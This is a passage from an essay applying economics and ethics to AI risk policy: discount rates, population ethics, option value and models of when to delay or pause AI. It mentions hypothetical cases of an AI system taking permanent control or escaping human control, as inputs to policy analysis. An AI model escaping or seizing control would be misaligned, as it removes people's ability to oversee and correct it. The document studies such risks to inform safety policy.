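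On 31 January 2025, in *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump ordered the White House budget office, OMB, to revoke the revision of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so in February. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (OMB, 2025) restored the 1992 circular for federal spending programs, which has a standard discount rate of 7%. *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the advocacy group EDGI, cites experts who object to the change in Circular A-4 under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. For now, 3% and 7% are again the official discount rates for regulation.

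Trump's order also requires agencies to drop ten existing rules for each new one and limits the total cost of new rules, whatever their benefits. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, uses a 7% discount rate to track those costs, according to its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. A lower discount rate would therefore not be enough to get an expensive AI safety rule approved, unless the rule qualified for an exemption such as the one for national security.

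### The chance of extinction as a discount rate

Stern's δ of 0.1% represented only the yearly chance that humanity would not survive, with nothing added for impatience. If that chance is M, humanity survives t years with probability (1 − M)^t, so expected well-being in year t is the well-being people would have if humanity survived, multiplied by this probability. With M at 0.1%, well-being in 100 years counts for about 90% of its full value, and well-being in 1,000 years for 37%. Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over a century is equivalent to about 0.1% a year, as much as Stern allowed for all causes combined.

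Growiec and Prettner show that population growth can outweigh the discount for extinction risk. If the population grows by 1% a year and everyone's well-being counts equally, each year matters more than the one before, even with a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, and the value of the future has no limit. If only the average well-being in each year counts, population size has no effect and the discount rate is again 0.1%.

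In Growiec and Prettner's model, people discount the future according to the risk they believe in, whatever the true risk is. The two economists think governments now behave as if the risk of extinction were about zero. The paradox of doom, in which awareness of the risk weakens the motive to prevent extinction, could also reinforce itself, because neglect would raise the risk and make people even more impatient. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure will work, because people can then approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time.

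That exception covers a lot of AI policy, since few people would support a costly delay that they expected to fail. The effect is also weak over short periods. Adding one percentage point to the discount rate reduces the value of a benefit ten years away by about 10%, compared with 63% for one a century away. If the danger from AI lies within the next decade or two, as Jones assumes, and a measure would remove a given share of it, then doubling the risk doubles the benefit, and the added impatience reduces that benefit only slightly. The paradox is more convincing for projects whose benefits arrive slowly. Growiec and Prettner derive it from theory and don't measure how much people's impatience responds to the risk.

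A high risk of extinction also makes a one-time cut in risk less valuable if the risk persists, a point the philosopher David Thorstad has pressed against longtermists, people who give great weight to how the long-term future goes. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last 1,000 more years, so removing 0.1 percentage point of risk this year alone adds about one year of human existence in expectation. With a constant risk of 1% a year, humanity can expect only 100 more years, and the same cut adds about five weeks. The prospect of a vast future therefore supports AI safety only if the danger is temporary. Many longtermists believe that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, but they need an argument that the risk will later fall, which a high estimate of today's risk does not provide.

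### Whether it is a loss if future people never exist

On the total view in population ethics, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of people whose existence depends on the choice. If future lives would be good on balance, extinction would prevent all of their well-being, in addition to killing everyone alive. The loss of future well-being grows in proportion to the number of people who would have lived.

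Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist have no lives that could have gone better, so on a strict version their absence is no loss. A catastrophe that causes extinction is still terrible on this view, because it kills everyone alive. But suppose that everybody became infertile and then lived out a long and happy life. Many people find it hard to accept that the only thing wrong would be any suffering the last generation felt from knowing it was the last, as the strict view implies.

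Strict person-affecting views also face what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Any large policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it changes who is alive. Suppose that an AI system takes permanent control and the people of 2200 have lives that are worth living but much poorer than ours. Without the takeover, different people would have been alive. The takeover is therefore not worse for the people who do live then, and on a strict view they have no complaint. Some philosophers avoid this problem by comparing how well off people are in each outcome, whoever they turn out to be. The takeover can then count as bad without an empty future counting as a loss.

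Critical-level views fall in between. On these views, an extra life improves the outcome only if its well-being exceeds some positive threshold, and it adds only the excess. They are meant to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, the total view's implication that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with wonderful lives.

The table applies the three views to an invented case in which extinction prevents 10 billion future lives. The critical level is 20, on a scale where zero is a life just worth living.

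| View | Loss if each life would have a well-being of 50 | Loss if each life would have a well-being of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 billion | 150 billion |
| Critical-level | 300 billion | −50 billion (a gain) |
| Strict person-affecting | 0 | 0 |

The negative entry reflects an awkward implication of a critical-level view, that it can be better for people with decent lives never to exist. Such a view can even rank creating miserable lives above creating decent ones. Adding 100 lives at 15 would count as worse than adding 10 lives at −20, which are bad for the people who live them.

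All three views count the deaths of people alive today in full. They disagree only about what to add for people not yet born, so the dispute matters only when a safety measure is too expensive to justify by its benefits to people alive today.

### What future people would pay

Cost-benefit analysis normally avoids such disputes by relying on willingness to pay. An analyst can at least guess at this for people who will exist whatever we do, using their likely incomes and tastes. But the method fails for people whose existence depends on the choice, because willingness to pay compares a person's situation with and without a change, and these people have no situation in one of the two outcomes. Once born, such a person might say that she would give up nearly everything rather than never have lived, but she can give that answer only in the outcome where she exists.

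The analyst can instead measure what living people would pay for the sake of later ones. Shulman and Thornley adopt this approach from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people lose something when a policy violates their moral commitments and that agencies should count the loss. The US Department of Justice has already done something similar. When it required buildings to be more accessible, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. One objection is that altruists care about other people's costs as well as their benefits, so the two should cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that the objection doesn't apply here because future generations won't pay for the protection we buy them.

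If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on measures that do little for people alive today, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilization. People might be willing to pay more if they thought about the subject more. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. These swings suggest that many people have no settled view, so any estimate of their willingness to pay will depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

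### Future generations in Jones's formula

Jones doesn't ask anyone. He adds a term to the value of life in his formula for the best level of safety spending:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × (value of life + value of future generations).

The new term is the ratio of future people counted to the present population, times the value of each future life. Jones counts only one future generation, equal in size to the present one. He values a newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so the bracket triples. In his baseline, optimal spending rises from 15.8% of GDP a year to 29.5%, and the remaining risk falls from 0.67% to 0.56%. Across his simulations, average optimal spending rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of simulations in which optimal spending is zero falls from 33% to 15%.

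These figures contain the same mismatch of units as his selfish calculation. Once the units are corrected, including one future generation raises the return on the first dollar of safety spending from 42 cents to about $1.26, and the best budget from zero to roughly 2.5% of GDP a year.

The formula is not limited to one generation. If the number of future people is 100 times the present population, or about 8,000 years' worth of people at today's population size, optimal spending in the corrected model is 46% of GDP a year for a decade. At a million times the present population, it is 97%.

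### Whether the argument demands too much

Shulman and Thornley think that results like these make it impossible for a democracy to base its policy on the value of all possible future people. Their argument has the following steps:

1. The number of people who could live in the future is enormous.
2. Their lives would be good in expectation.
3. Other things equal, it is better if the future contains more good lives.
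4. So it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed.
5. So even a minuscule cut in the risk of existential catastrophe is worth extreme costs to people alive today.
6. Most people care only to a limited extent whether future generations exist, and would not accept those costs.
7. A democratic government cannot adopt and maintain a policy that most of its citizens reject.

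Thorstad's calculation casts doubt on the first step, because a lasting high risk would make the expected future short. Someone with a person-affecting view rejects the third step. Someone who defends a critical level needs more than the second step, because lives have to be good enough to exceed that level. Shulman and Thornley note that longtermists themselves disagree here, and that some care more about preventing future suffering than about ensuring that future people exist.

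The fifth step follows from the fourth by multiplication, and philosophers call the most extreme results fanaticism. In the running example, suppose that 34 billion future Americans count and that each of their lives is worth $10 million. The $1 trillion delay would then have to lower the risk by one in 340,000 to break even. Shulman and Thornley write that a government that reasoned this way might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carried even a slight risk, and build underground colonies whose residents would be permanently cut off from the rest of the world. To pay for this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut Social Security, medical care and parks. Citizens might also have to wait longer for cures.

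None of this shows that the first four steps are false. A longtermist can accept all seven steps and conclude that voters are mistaken about what matters, or that she should press for as much protection as they will tolerate. She can also give future generations some weight without giving them overwhelming weight, as Jones does. That avoids the extreme demands, but she then needs a reason for the weight she chooses. Shulman and Thornley would base it on what living people are willing to pay.

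They also claim that longtermists would lose little by this, because many of the best ways to prevent extinction are already worth funding for the sake of people alive today, and each further measure reduces the risk by less. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point. An early-warning system that halves the second chance would also cut it by half a point on its own, but by only a quarter of a point once the research is safer.

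The longtermist's best reply is that a policy providing "almost as much" safety may be much less valuable. Removing another 0.01 percentage points of risk through a stricter policy would be worth $34 trillion if the calculation includes 34 billion future Americans. It is also unclear whether returns fall so steeply for AI. The two policies hardly differ if research on the scale of Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion AI budget is enough, but they could differ a great deal if safety requires slowing the industry down.

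Shulman and Thornley answer that a longtermist movement suspected of wanting to go further will lose the public's trust and achieve less for everyone. They want longtermists to commit, in private as well as in public, to policies that pass a cost-benefit test based on what living people would pay, including what they would pay to benefit future generations. Longtermists would give up little by applying this test to a research budget, but could give up a lot by applying it to a delay. If the $1 trillion delay were worth only about $400 billion to Americans alive today, a longtermist who kept the commitment would have to oppose it unless those Americans would pay roughly $1,750 more each for the sake of future generations.

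## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting to learn

So far in the running example, the country has paid $1 trillion for a year's delay that only lowers the risk. But the developers may also learn during that year whether the new models are dangerous, and they can then decide again whether to release them. The value of that second decision depends on whether they could have undone a release that went wrong.

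### Two meanings of "irreversible"

Every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time only runs forward. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. He thinks people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two narrower ideas in mind.

Harm can be irreversible in the sense that nothing can replace what is lost. When a species dies out, money doesn't make up for it, even if people would have paid only a limited amount to save it. This idea describes the kind of loss, but it doesn't provide a rule for how much to spend on preventing it.

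The other idea, from economics, is that a step is irreversible if it closes off later choices. A company that has paid for an advertising campaign can't get the money back if the product flops. The loss may be ordinary, but the company would have done better to wait if it was about to learn that nobody wanted the product.

A loss can be irreversible in one of these senses without the other. If a patient dies while regulators are testing a drug, nothing can replace her, but the regulators can still approve or reject the drug. Human extinction is irreversible in both senses, and so is a permanent loss of control to AI, even if everyone survives it.

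### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a redwood forest that a government could either preserve or open to loggers. If the government preserves the forest this year, it can still log it next year, but it can't undo logging. When the government expects to know more next year about what the forest is worth, preserving it has the extra benefit of keeping the choice open until then, which economists call option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same result with a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

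In a hypothetical case, an AI system has a 90% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 100, but waiting to release it reduces that to 90. If it is harmful, releasing it causes a permanent loss of 500.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release only if safe | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 90 | −500 | 31 |

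Releasing the system now is worth 40, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting is worth about twice as much if it reveals whether the system is harmful. This result depends on the loss being permanent. If the developer could withdraw a harmful system after a loss of only 50, releasing now would be worth 85, and there would be no reason to wait.

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business. Suppose a factory costs $1 million and earns $100,000 this year. From next year it will earn either $150,000 or $50,000 a year forever, with equal probability. At a 10% discount rate, building it now yields an expected profit of $100,000. If the company waits a year and builds only if earnings turn out high, the expected profit is about $295,000, discounted to today.

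Two measures of option value sometimes differ. Arrow and Fisher subtract the value of waiting without learning from the value of waiting with learning, which gives 81 − 31 = 50 in the AI example. Dixit and Pindyck subtract the value of the best plan when postponement is impossible from the value of the best plan when it is possible, which gives 81 − 40 = 41. The measures agree only if waiting would be the better choice even without learning, though Fisher (1997) argues in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that they are formally equivalent. Waiting without learning is not the better choice here, so the measures differ by 9, the average loss from waiting.

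Option value is also easy to count twice. Suppose that in the running example there is a 1% chance that the next models would kill everyone. A year of research would uncover the danger in a tenth of those cases, and the developers would then hold the models back. This produces the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, so the $3.4 trillion already includes the value of learning, and adding a premium for irreversibility would count it again. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, argue more generally that a correct analysis needs no separate entry for option value. The correction is for analyses that replaced uncertain outcomes with their averages and ignored the chance to decide again later. Fisher and Hanemann also stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that irreversible steps are always wrong.

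### Whether we learn by waiting or by using

If people learn nothing by waiting, waiting is worth 31 and releasing the system now is worth 40. The main dispute about option value and AI is therefore over how people discover harms. There is a case for delay if researchers can discover them before release, but if harms appear only when millions of people use a system, delay postpones both the discovery and the benefits.

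The dispute is older than modern AI. In the 1980s Fisher and Hanemann answered critics who objected that a government may have to develop land to learn what development does. They agreed that this strengthens the case for some development. For example, an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. But they thought separate research could more often reveal environmental harms, such as studying the medicinal properties of a forest's plants before anyone cuts the forest down. They also asked how much development it takes to learn, since there is no need to open a whole oil field if a few wells are enough.

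In AI, the equivalent of a few wells is a trial with a small group of users. Suppose that releasing the system in the example to 1% of users during the wait reveals whether it is harmful. If the harm is proportional to use, a harmful system causes a loss of 5 instead of 500, and the trial is worth 80.5, almost as much as learning from research. If even one copy in use could cause the whole loss, the trial is worth only 31. The case for learning through small trials is therefore stronger for harms like bad medical advice, where each user adds a little damage. It is much weaker when the danger is a system that escapes human control, unless smaller failures give warning first.

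### A model in which time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the industries using it can't switch back and keep causing damage that grows with the technology's power. Society learns about this risk just by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, however few industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before adoption is widespread.

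In this model, adoption should start slowly and accelerate later. An industry should adopt the technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance that the industry can't switch back, times the loss if it can't.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which the new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the industries using the technology can't switch back to the old one, and the damage is one to five times an industry's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves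 by 3.8%.

A better technology should spread more slowly, but only if the damage it could do is greater than the output it produces. This is partly because more powerful technologies can do more damage. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them, while a disaster would do great harm. For smaller harms, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

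These delays are long partly because the model assumes that the new technology is no more productive than the old one at the start, so waiting sacrifices no output at first. In the 2.6% case, the model's formula implies that no industry should adopt for the first 18 years. If the new technology were 20% more productive from the outset, the first industries should adopt after about three years, though the last should still wait about 35. Acemoglu and Lensman say that the right values are very uncertain. They also measure harm as lost output, which is a poor measure of the harm from extinction.

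In the model, companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early. A tax on each industry's use of the technology could correct this if the government knew the damage in each one. A government with less information could keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date.

### A model in which only use reveals the danger

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that learning depends on adoption. Its model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted AI, so they learn nothing if they don't adopt it at all.

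Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if harmful, damage of 5. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 20%. Now suppose the probability is 30% and society can withdraw AI after the first period. Full adoption loses 0.5 on average in that period but reveals whether AI is harmful. Society then keeps AI only if it is safe, which is worth 0.7 on average in the second period. Adoption is therefore worth 0.2 overall, even though the probability of harm is above the 20% threshold.

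If adoption is permanent, the chance to learn moves both optimists and pessimists toward partial adoption. With a 15% probability of harm, society should start with about 70% of possible uses instead of all of them, because it could not undo adoption if the technology proved harmful. With a 22% probability, it should start with about 44% instead of none, to find out whether the rest are worth adopting.

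The table gives Gans's general results for how the prospect of learning changes the best level of adoption in the first period.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals harm | More adoption | Less if AI already looked worthwhile; otherwise more or no change |
| Research reveals harm without use | No change | Less if AI already looked worthwhile; otherwise no change |

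Gans mostly has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society would survive and could respond to. He also argues that laboratory tests miss what happens once people change their behavior. A test may show that students use a chatbot to cheat, but not whether schools will eventually teach better with it. This is a good argument for releasing systems whose worst effects society would survive. It doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to use what people had learned in the second period.

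### Speed limits that change with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both as time passes and as the technology is used. A company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. It knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator does. But it is keener to take risks, because it gains more than society does if things go well or bears less of the harm if they go badly. The regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly how keen it is.

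They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may have scaled up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the point where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and raises the cap as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might let a developer double the size of its models this year, and double it again next year if tests find nothing worrying.

If the company reaches the cap, society gets the outcome that the regulator would have chosen on its own information. If the company stops short, it must have learned something that makes going further look bad even to a risk-taker, so stopping is better for society too. The regulator therefore never does worse on average than if it had made every decision itself. Taxing the company below the cap would lose this guarantee, because the tax might discourage uses that would benefit society. Koh and Sanguanmoo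 also prove that, among policies with the guarantee, only the speed limit gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later.

The proof doesn't determine how high the cap should be. To set it, the regulator has to judge the probability of harm and the size of the gains and losses, which is the hard part of every calculation so far. The model also has only one company, so it doesn't cover a race in which a cap binds only some developers.

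Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4 now looks premature, because stronger models have not caused significant harm and building them has taught us a lot. The absence of harm is weak evidence that the letter was premature, since in the AI system example waiting is the right choice even though it proves unnecessary nine times out of ten. The lessons developers learned from building stronger models matter more, because they suggest that developers would have learned less during a pause.

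### When waiting is irreversible too

Delay can also do permanent harm. Sunstein notes that cutting greenhouse gas emissions requires irrecoverable investments and may lead countries to build nuclear plants, which carry their own irreversible risks. If AI is delayed, people will die of diseases it might have helped to cure, and a country that pauses may permanently lose its lead to a rival.

These two losses affect the calculation differently. The deaths are permanent, but society can still release the system later, so they add to the cost of waiting, which may be much larger than 10, without reducing the value of what society learns. A lost lead can destroy that value, because the country may learn that the system is dangerous only when it can no longer prevent its release.

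Suppose a rival may release the same system untested during the wait, and only an immediate release by the country would prevent this. If the rival did release it, the rival would keep all the benefits, everyone would share the harm, and the expected result would be a loss of 50. Waiting is worth less than releasing now if the chance of this exceeds about 31%. But if the rival would release its system whatever the country did, the risk of its release is a much weaker reason to hurry.

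Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out how a rival limits the time available for safety research. In his scenario, AI development takes 18 months at full speed, and the leading developer can take up to 12 months longer before a rival catches up. To keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a fixed ceiling, the developer must halve the danger of its final model almost six times. With all its computing power devoted to safety, this takes about 17 months, within the 30 available. If safety research were half as productive, which nobody can rule out, it would take about 34 months, and the developer would have to exceed the ceiling or miss the deadline. Gan adds that a pause doesn't remove the danger from models already in use.

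### How much a delay has to teach

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it yields imperfect information. In the AI system example, research that detects a harmful system only 18% of the time justifies waiting, provided it never classifies a safe system as harmful. If the research always detects harm, waiting is still worthwhile even if up to half of all safe systems are wrongly classified as harmful. With perfect research, waiting is justified even if the delay loses as much as 55 of the 100.

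If the chance of harm is below about 2%, releasing the system now is better than waiting to learn whether it is harmful, because the losses from waiting exceed the expected harm it prevents. This threshold falls as the potential loss grows. For extinction it is extremely low, so a delay can make sense at probabilities that would be negligible for an ordinary product.

Learning is also worthless unless somebody acts on it. If developers ignored half of all warnings, research would have to uncover 36% of harmful systems instead of 18%. In the running example, where there is a 1% chance that the next models would kill everyone, a year's delay whose only benefit was learning would be worthwhile if it revealed the danger in about 3% of the cases where it existed and the four developers then stopped. Research could meet that threshold fairly easily, but stopping may be harder for the companies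 because each will have spent the year waiting to release a product.

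## What delay costs: benefits and lives lost by waiting

The $1 trillion cost of delay in the running example includes only losses to customers and developers. It leaves out people who die because medical advances that depend on better AI arrive a year later, and the protection that better AI might offer against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

Counting the lives lost by waiting could reverse the result. The delay has a net benefit of $2.4 trillion, which is the value of 240,000 lives at $10 million each. About 3 million Americans die every year. If the postponed models would eventually have cut the death rate by 8%, and the delay sets back every step toward that reduction by a year, about 240,000 more people die and the net benefit disappears. An 8% reduction is a lot to expect from one generation of models, but optimists expect far more from AI as a whole. The loss would be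 smaller if developers made up the lost time afterward. It would also be smaller if the analyst counted years of life instead of lives, because most people who die in a given year are old.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In one example, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. If someone with 40 years left has a VSL of $10 million, each year of her life is worth $250,000. Jones puts average US consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. A 1% chance of extinction then costs 6% of consumption, less than the 10% that AI adds, so society should keep using AI. At a 2% chance, the cost is 12%, more than AI adds, so society should stop immediately.

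The 2% result is sensitive to the consumption figure used. In the later paper on safety spending, Jones uses average consumption of $56,000. A year of life is then worth about 4.5 years of consumption, the cost at a 2% risk is 9%, and stopping immediately is no longer the best choice.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. If AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should stop developing it once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on η, the term in the Ramsey formula for how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, consumption must first grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings the total risk of extinction to 1 in 3. If η is 2, consumption must grow by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and brings the total risk to 4%.

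Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently improves life. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| η | Consumption grows 10% a year instead of 2% | The same growth, and half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

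If η is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. At an η of 2 or 3, Americans are already fairly close to it, so even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. Poorer people are further from the ceiling and would accept larger risks. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that with realistic risk aversion, a planner who cannot eliminate the risk of extinction may prefer not to develop transformative AI.

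This ceiling does not apply to longer lives. Halving the yearly chance of death from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. At Jones's discount rate, the extra years make the future worth about a third more, so a gamble to gain them is worth taking at any risk below about 25%. This explains most of the jump from 4.9% to 29%.

In Jones's model, a lower discount rate, which gives the distant future more weight, makes people more cautious only if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because fewer deaths mean that the population grows faster forever. In a simpler case with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive, and someone who simply adds up well-being would accept a risk of up to 50% for that.

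In Jones's model, society can use AI or give it up, but it cannot wait for AI to become safer. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while research can still lower the risk. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) adds pauses to the model. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden found that a pause is sometimes the best choice.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) centers his calculation on the lives lost by waiting. He notes that 170,000 people die every day and argues that an AI far more capable than humans could cure diseases and reverse aging. On this view, building it is like performing risky surgery on a patient who will die without it.

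The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If everyone's yearly risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Launching such an AI now, rather than never, raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

This threshold gives a year of life many centuries away the same weight as next year. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the 40 years about 18, so the threshold falls to 44%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33% without discounting and 15% with it.

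Even when the risk is below the threshold, launching now may not be best, because safety research may lower the risk during a delay. In Bostrom's timing model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the chance of dying before the launch. The table applies his formula to several cases.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in that risk | Best delay without discounting | Best delay at 3% |
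|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | a tenth | none | none |
| 20% | a hundredth | none | none |
| 20% | a tenth | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 20% | half | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | a tenth | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow, and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. Discounting favors delay because most of the extra life AI could bring is centuries away, while in a catastrophe people would lose the near-term years they value most. Discounting instead favors an earlier launch if life afterward would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

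However, the formula overstates how many people die during a short delay. It makes death equally likely in every year, so one person in 40 dies in the first year. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real figure is about one in 130, because most people alive today will die decades from now. With the real death rate and no discounting, the best delay in the third row is around ten years instead of eight months.

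Even so, the running example looks worse on Bostrom's assumptions. The year's delay cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If it also postponed the end of aging by a year, it would have to cut the risk by about 2.4 points to break even, or 0.7 points at the real death rate.

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more detailed model, in which the pace of safety research changes. Before the system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year, and then returns diminish. The best plan is usually to build the system, then pause for a few months or years before putting it into general use. In many cases it is also better to build the system sooner.

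Correcting the death rate affects this advice less than it affects the simple formula. When Bostrom assumes that deaths during the pause become as rare as they would be after a successful launch, the best pause at a 3% discount rate gets longer, but not dramatically. If developers can test the system, they should also use the results to choose when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance.

A badly timed pause may do harm. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so AI may advance in a dangerous leap when the pause ends. A temporary pause may also become permanent. Bostrom says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy, for reasons such as these.

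### Objections to counting life-years

Bostrom counts only people who are alive today. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that many of them, himself included, care about future generations, and that most people would reject outright a large chance of human extinction in exchange for a very long life. Bostrom does consider concern for others. He argues that old people may favor delay for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may favor speed for their parents' sake, so the two roughly cancel. Here he considers only concern for living people and gives no weight to a wish that humanity should continue.

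Bostrom presents the restriction as a way to examine one moral perspective at a time and leaves the others to future work. But the choice of perspective may decide the answer. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction.

Häggström also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. In a cost-benefit analysis, that favors valuing safety by the compensation people would demand to accept the danger rather than by what they would pay to avoid it.

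Another objection is that the calculation simply adds up years of life. At a 96% risk of universal death, the 4% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 56 years, so the gamble beats a normal 40 years. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. If later years count for less than earlier ones, at a rate taken from health surveys, the 44% threshold falls to about 35%. The surveys cover lives of ordinary length, so applying that rate to 1,400 years is guesswork.

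Adding up years also hides who gains and who loses. A sick 80-year-old has little to lose from an early launch, whereas a healthy 20-year-old risks most of her life and could easily wait. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favors speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose. Someone who thinks 70 years make a full life would side with the young. Bostrom's answer is that long lives seem less valuable now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. Even today, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

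Bostrom calls the assumption of 1,400 years conservative because it ignores cures for other causes of death and more radical possibilities such as uploading minds to computers. The case for short delays depends heavily on this assumption. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the best delay in the table's third row would rise from eight months to about 11 years without discounting, even at the formula's exaggerated death rate. Medical progress without superintelligence would also lengthen the best delay. Bostrom agrees that waiting 50 years for safer AI might make sense if people expected the rate of aging to fall by 90% within five years anyway.

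### Whether faster growth shortens a dangerous period

Delay also prolongs exposure to dangers that already exist. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies how the speed of technological progress affects the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. It distinguishes state risk from transition risk. State risk builds up for as long as a civilization stays at a given level of technology, while transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established (Goff, 2025).

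If all risk is state risk, faster progress lowers total risk. If humanity needs 100 years to get from a dangerous technology to one that makes it safe, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.2% in each year, the total risk is 18%. Doubling the speed of progress cuts that to 9.5%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and then fall as countries get richer, and faster growth makes the safer period come sooner.

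Some readers of Aschenbrenner's earlier work doubted that growth was safer than stagnation. One commenter on *Existential risk and economic growth* argued that stopping growth would reduce the risk to almost nothing, because nobody would invent dangerous technologies. Another, on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggested that stagnation might be better if the risk is low today and a high peak lies ahead. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that stagnation is not safe if any risky technology already exists, so the safest rate of growth is usually above zero. But they accept that permanent stagnation could avoid the transition risk of advanced experiments. Faster growth also adds transition risk if doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the danger per year.

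These results are weak evidence against delaying AI, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly consider speeding up all technology, including safety technology, whereas delaying frontier models could let safety research catch up. Their argument does establish that exposure to other dangers should be counted among the costs of delay. In the running example, if the postponed AI would have ended dangers as large as the 0.1% a year that Stern allowed for, a year's delay would add 0.1 percentage point of risk, cancelling the whole benefit of the delay.

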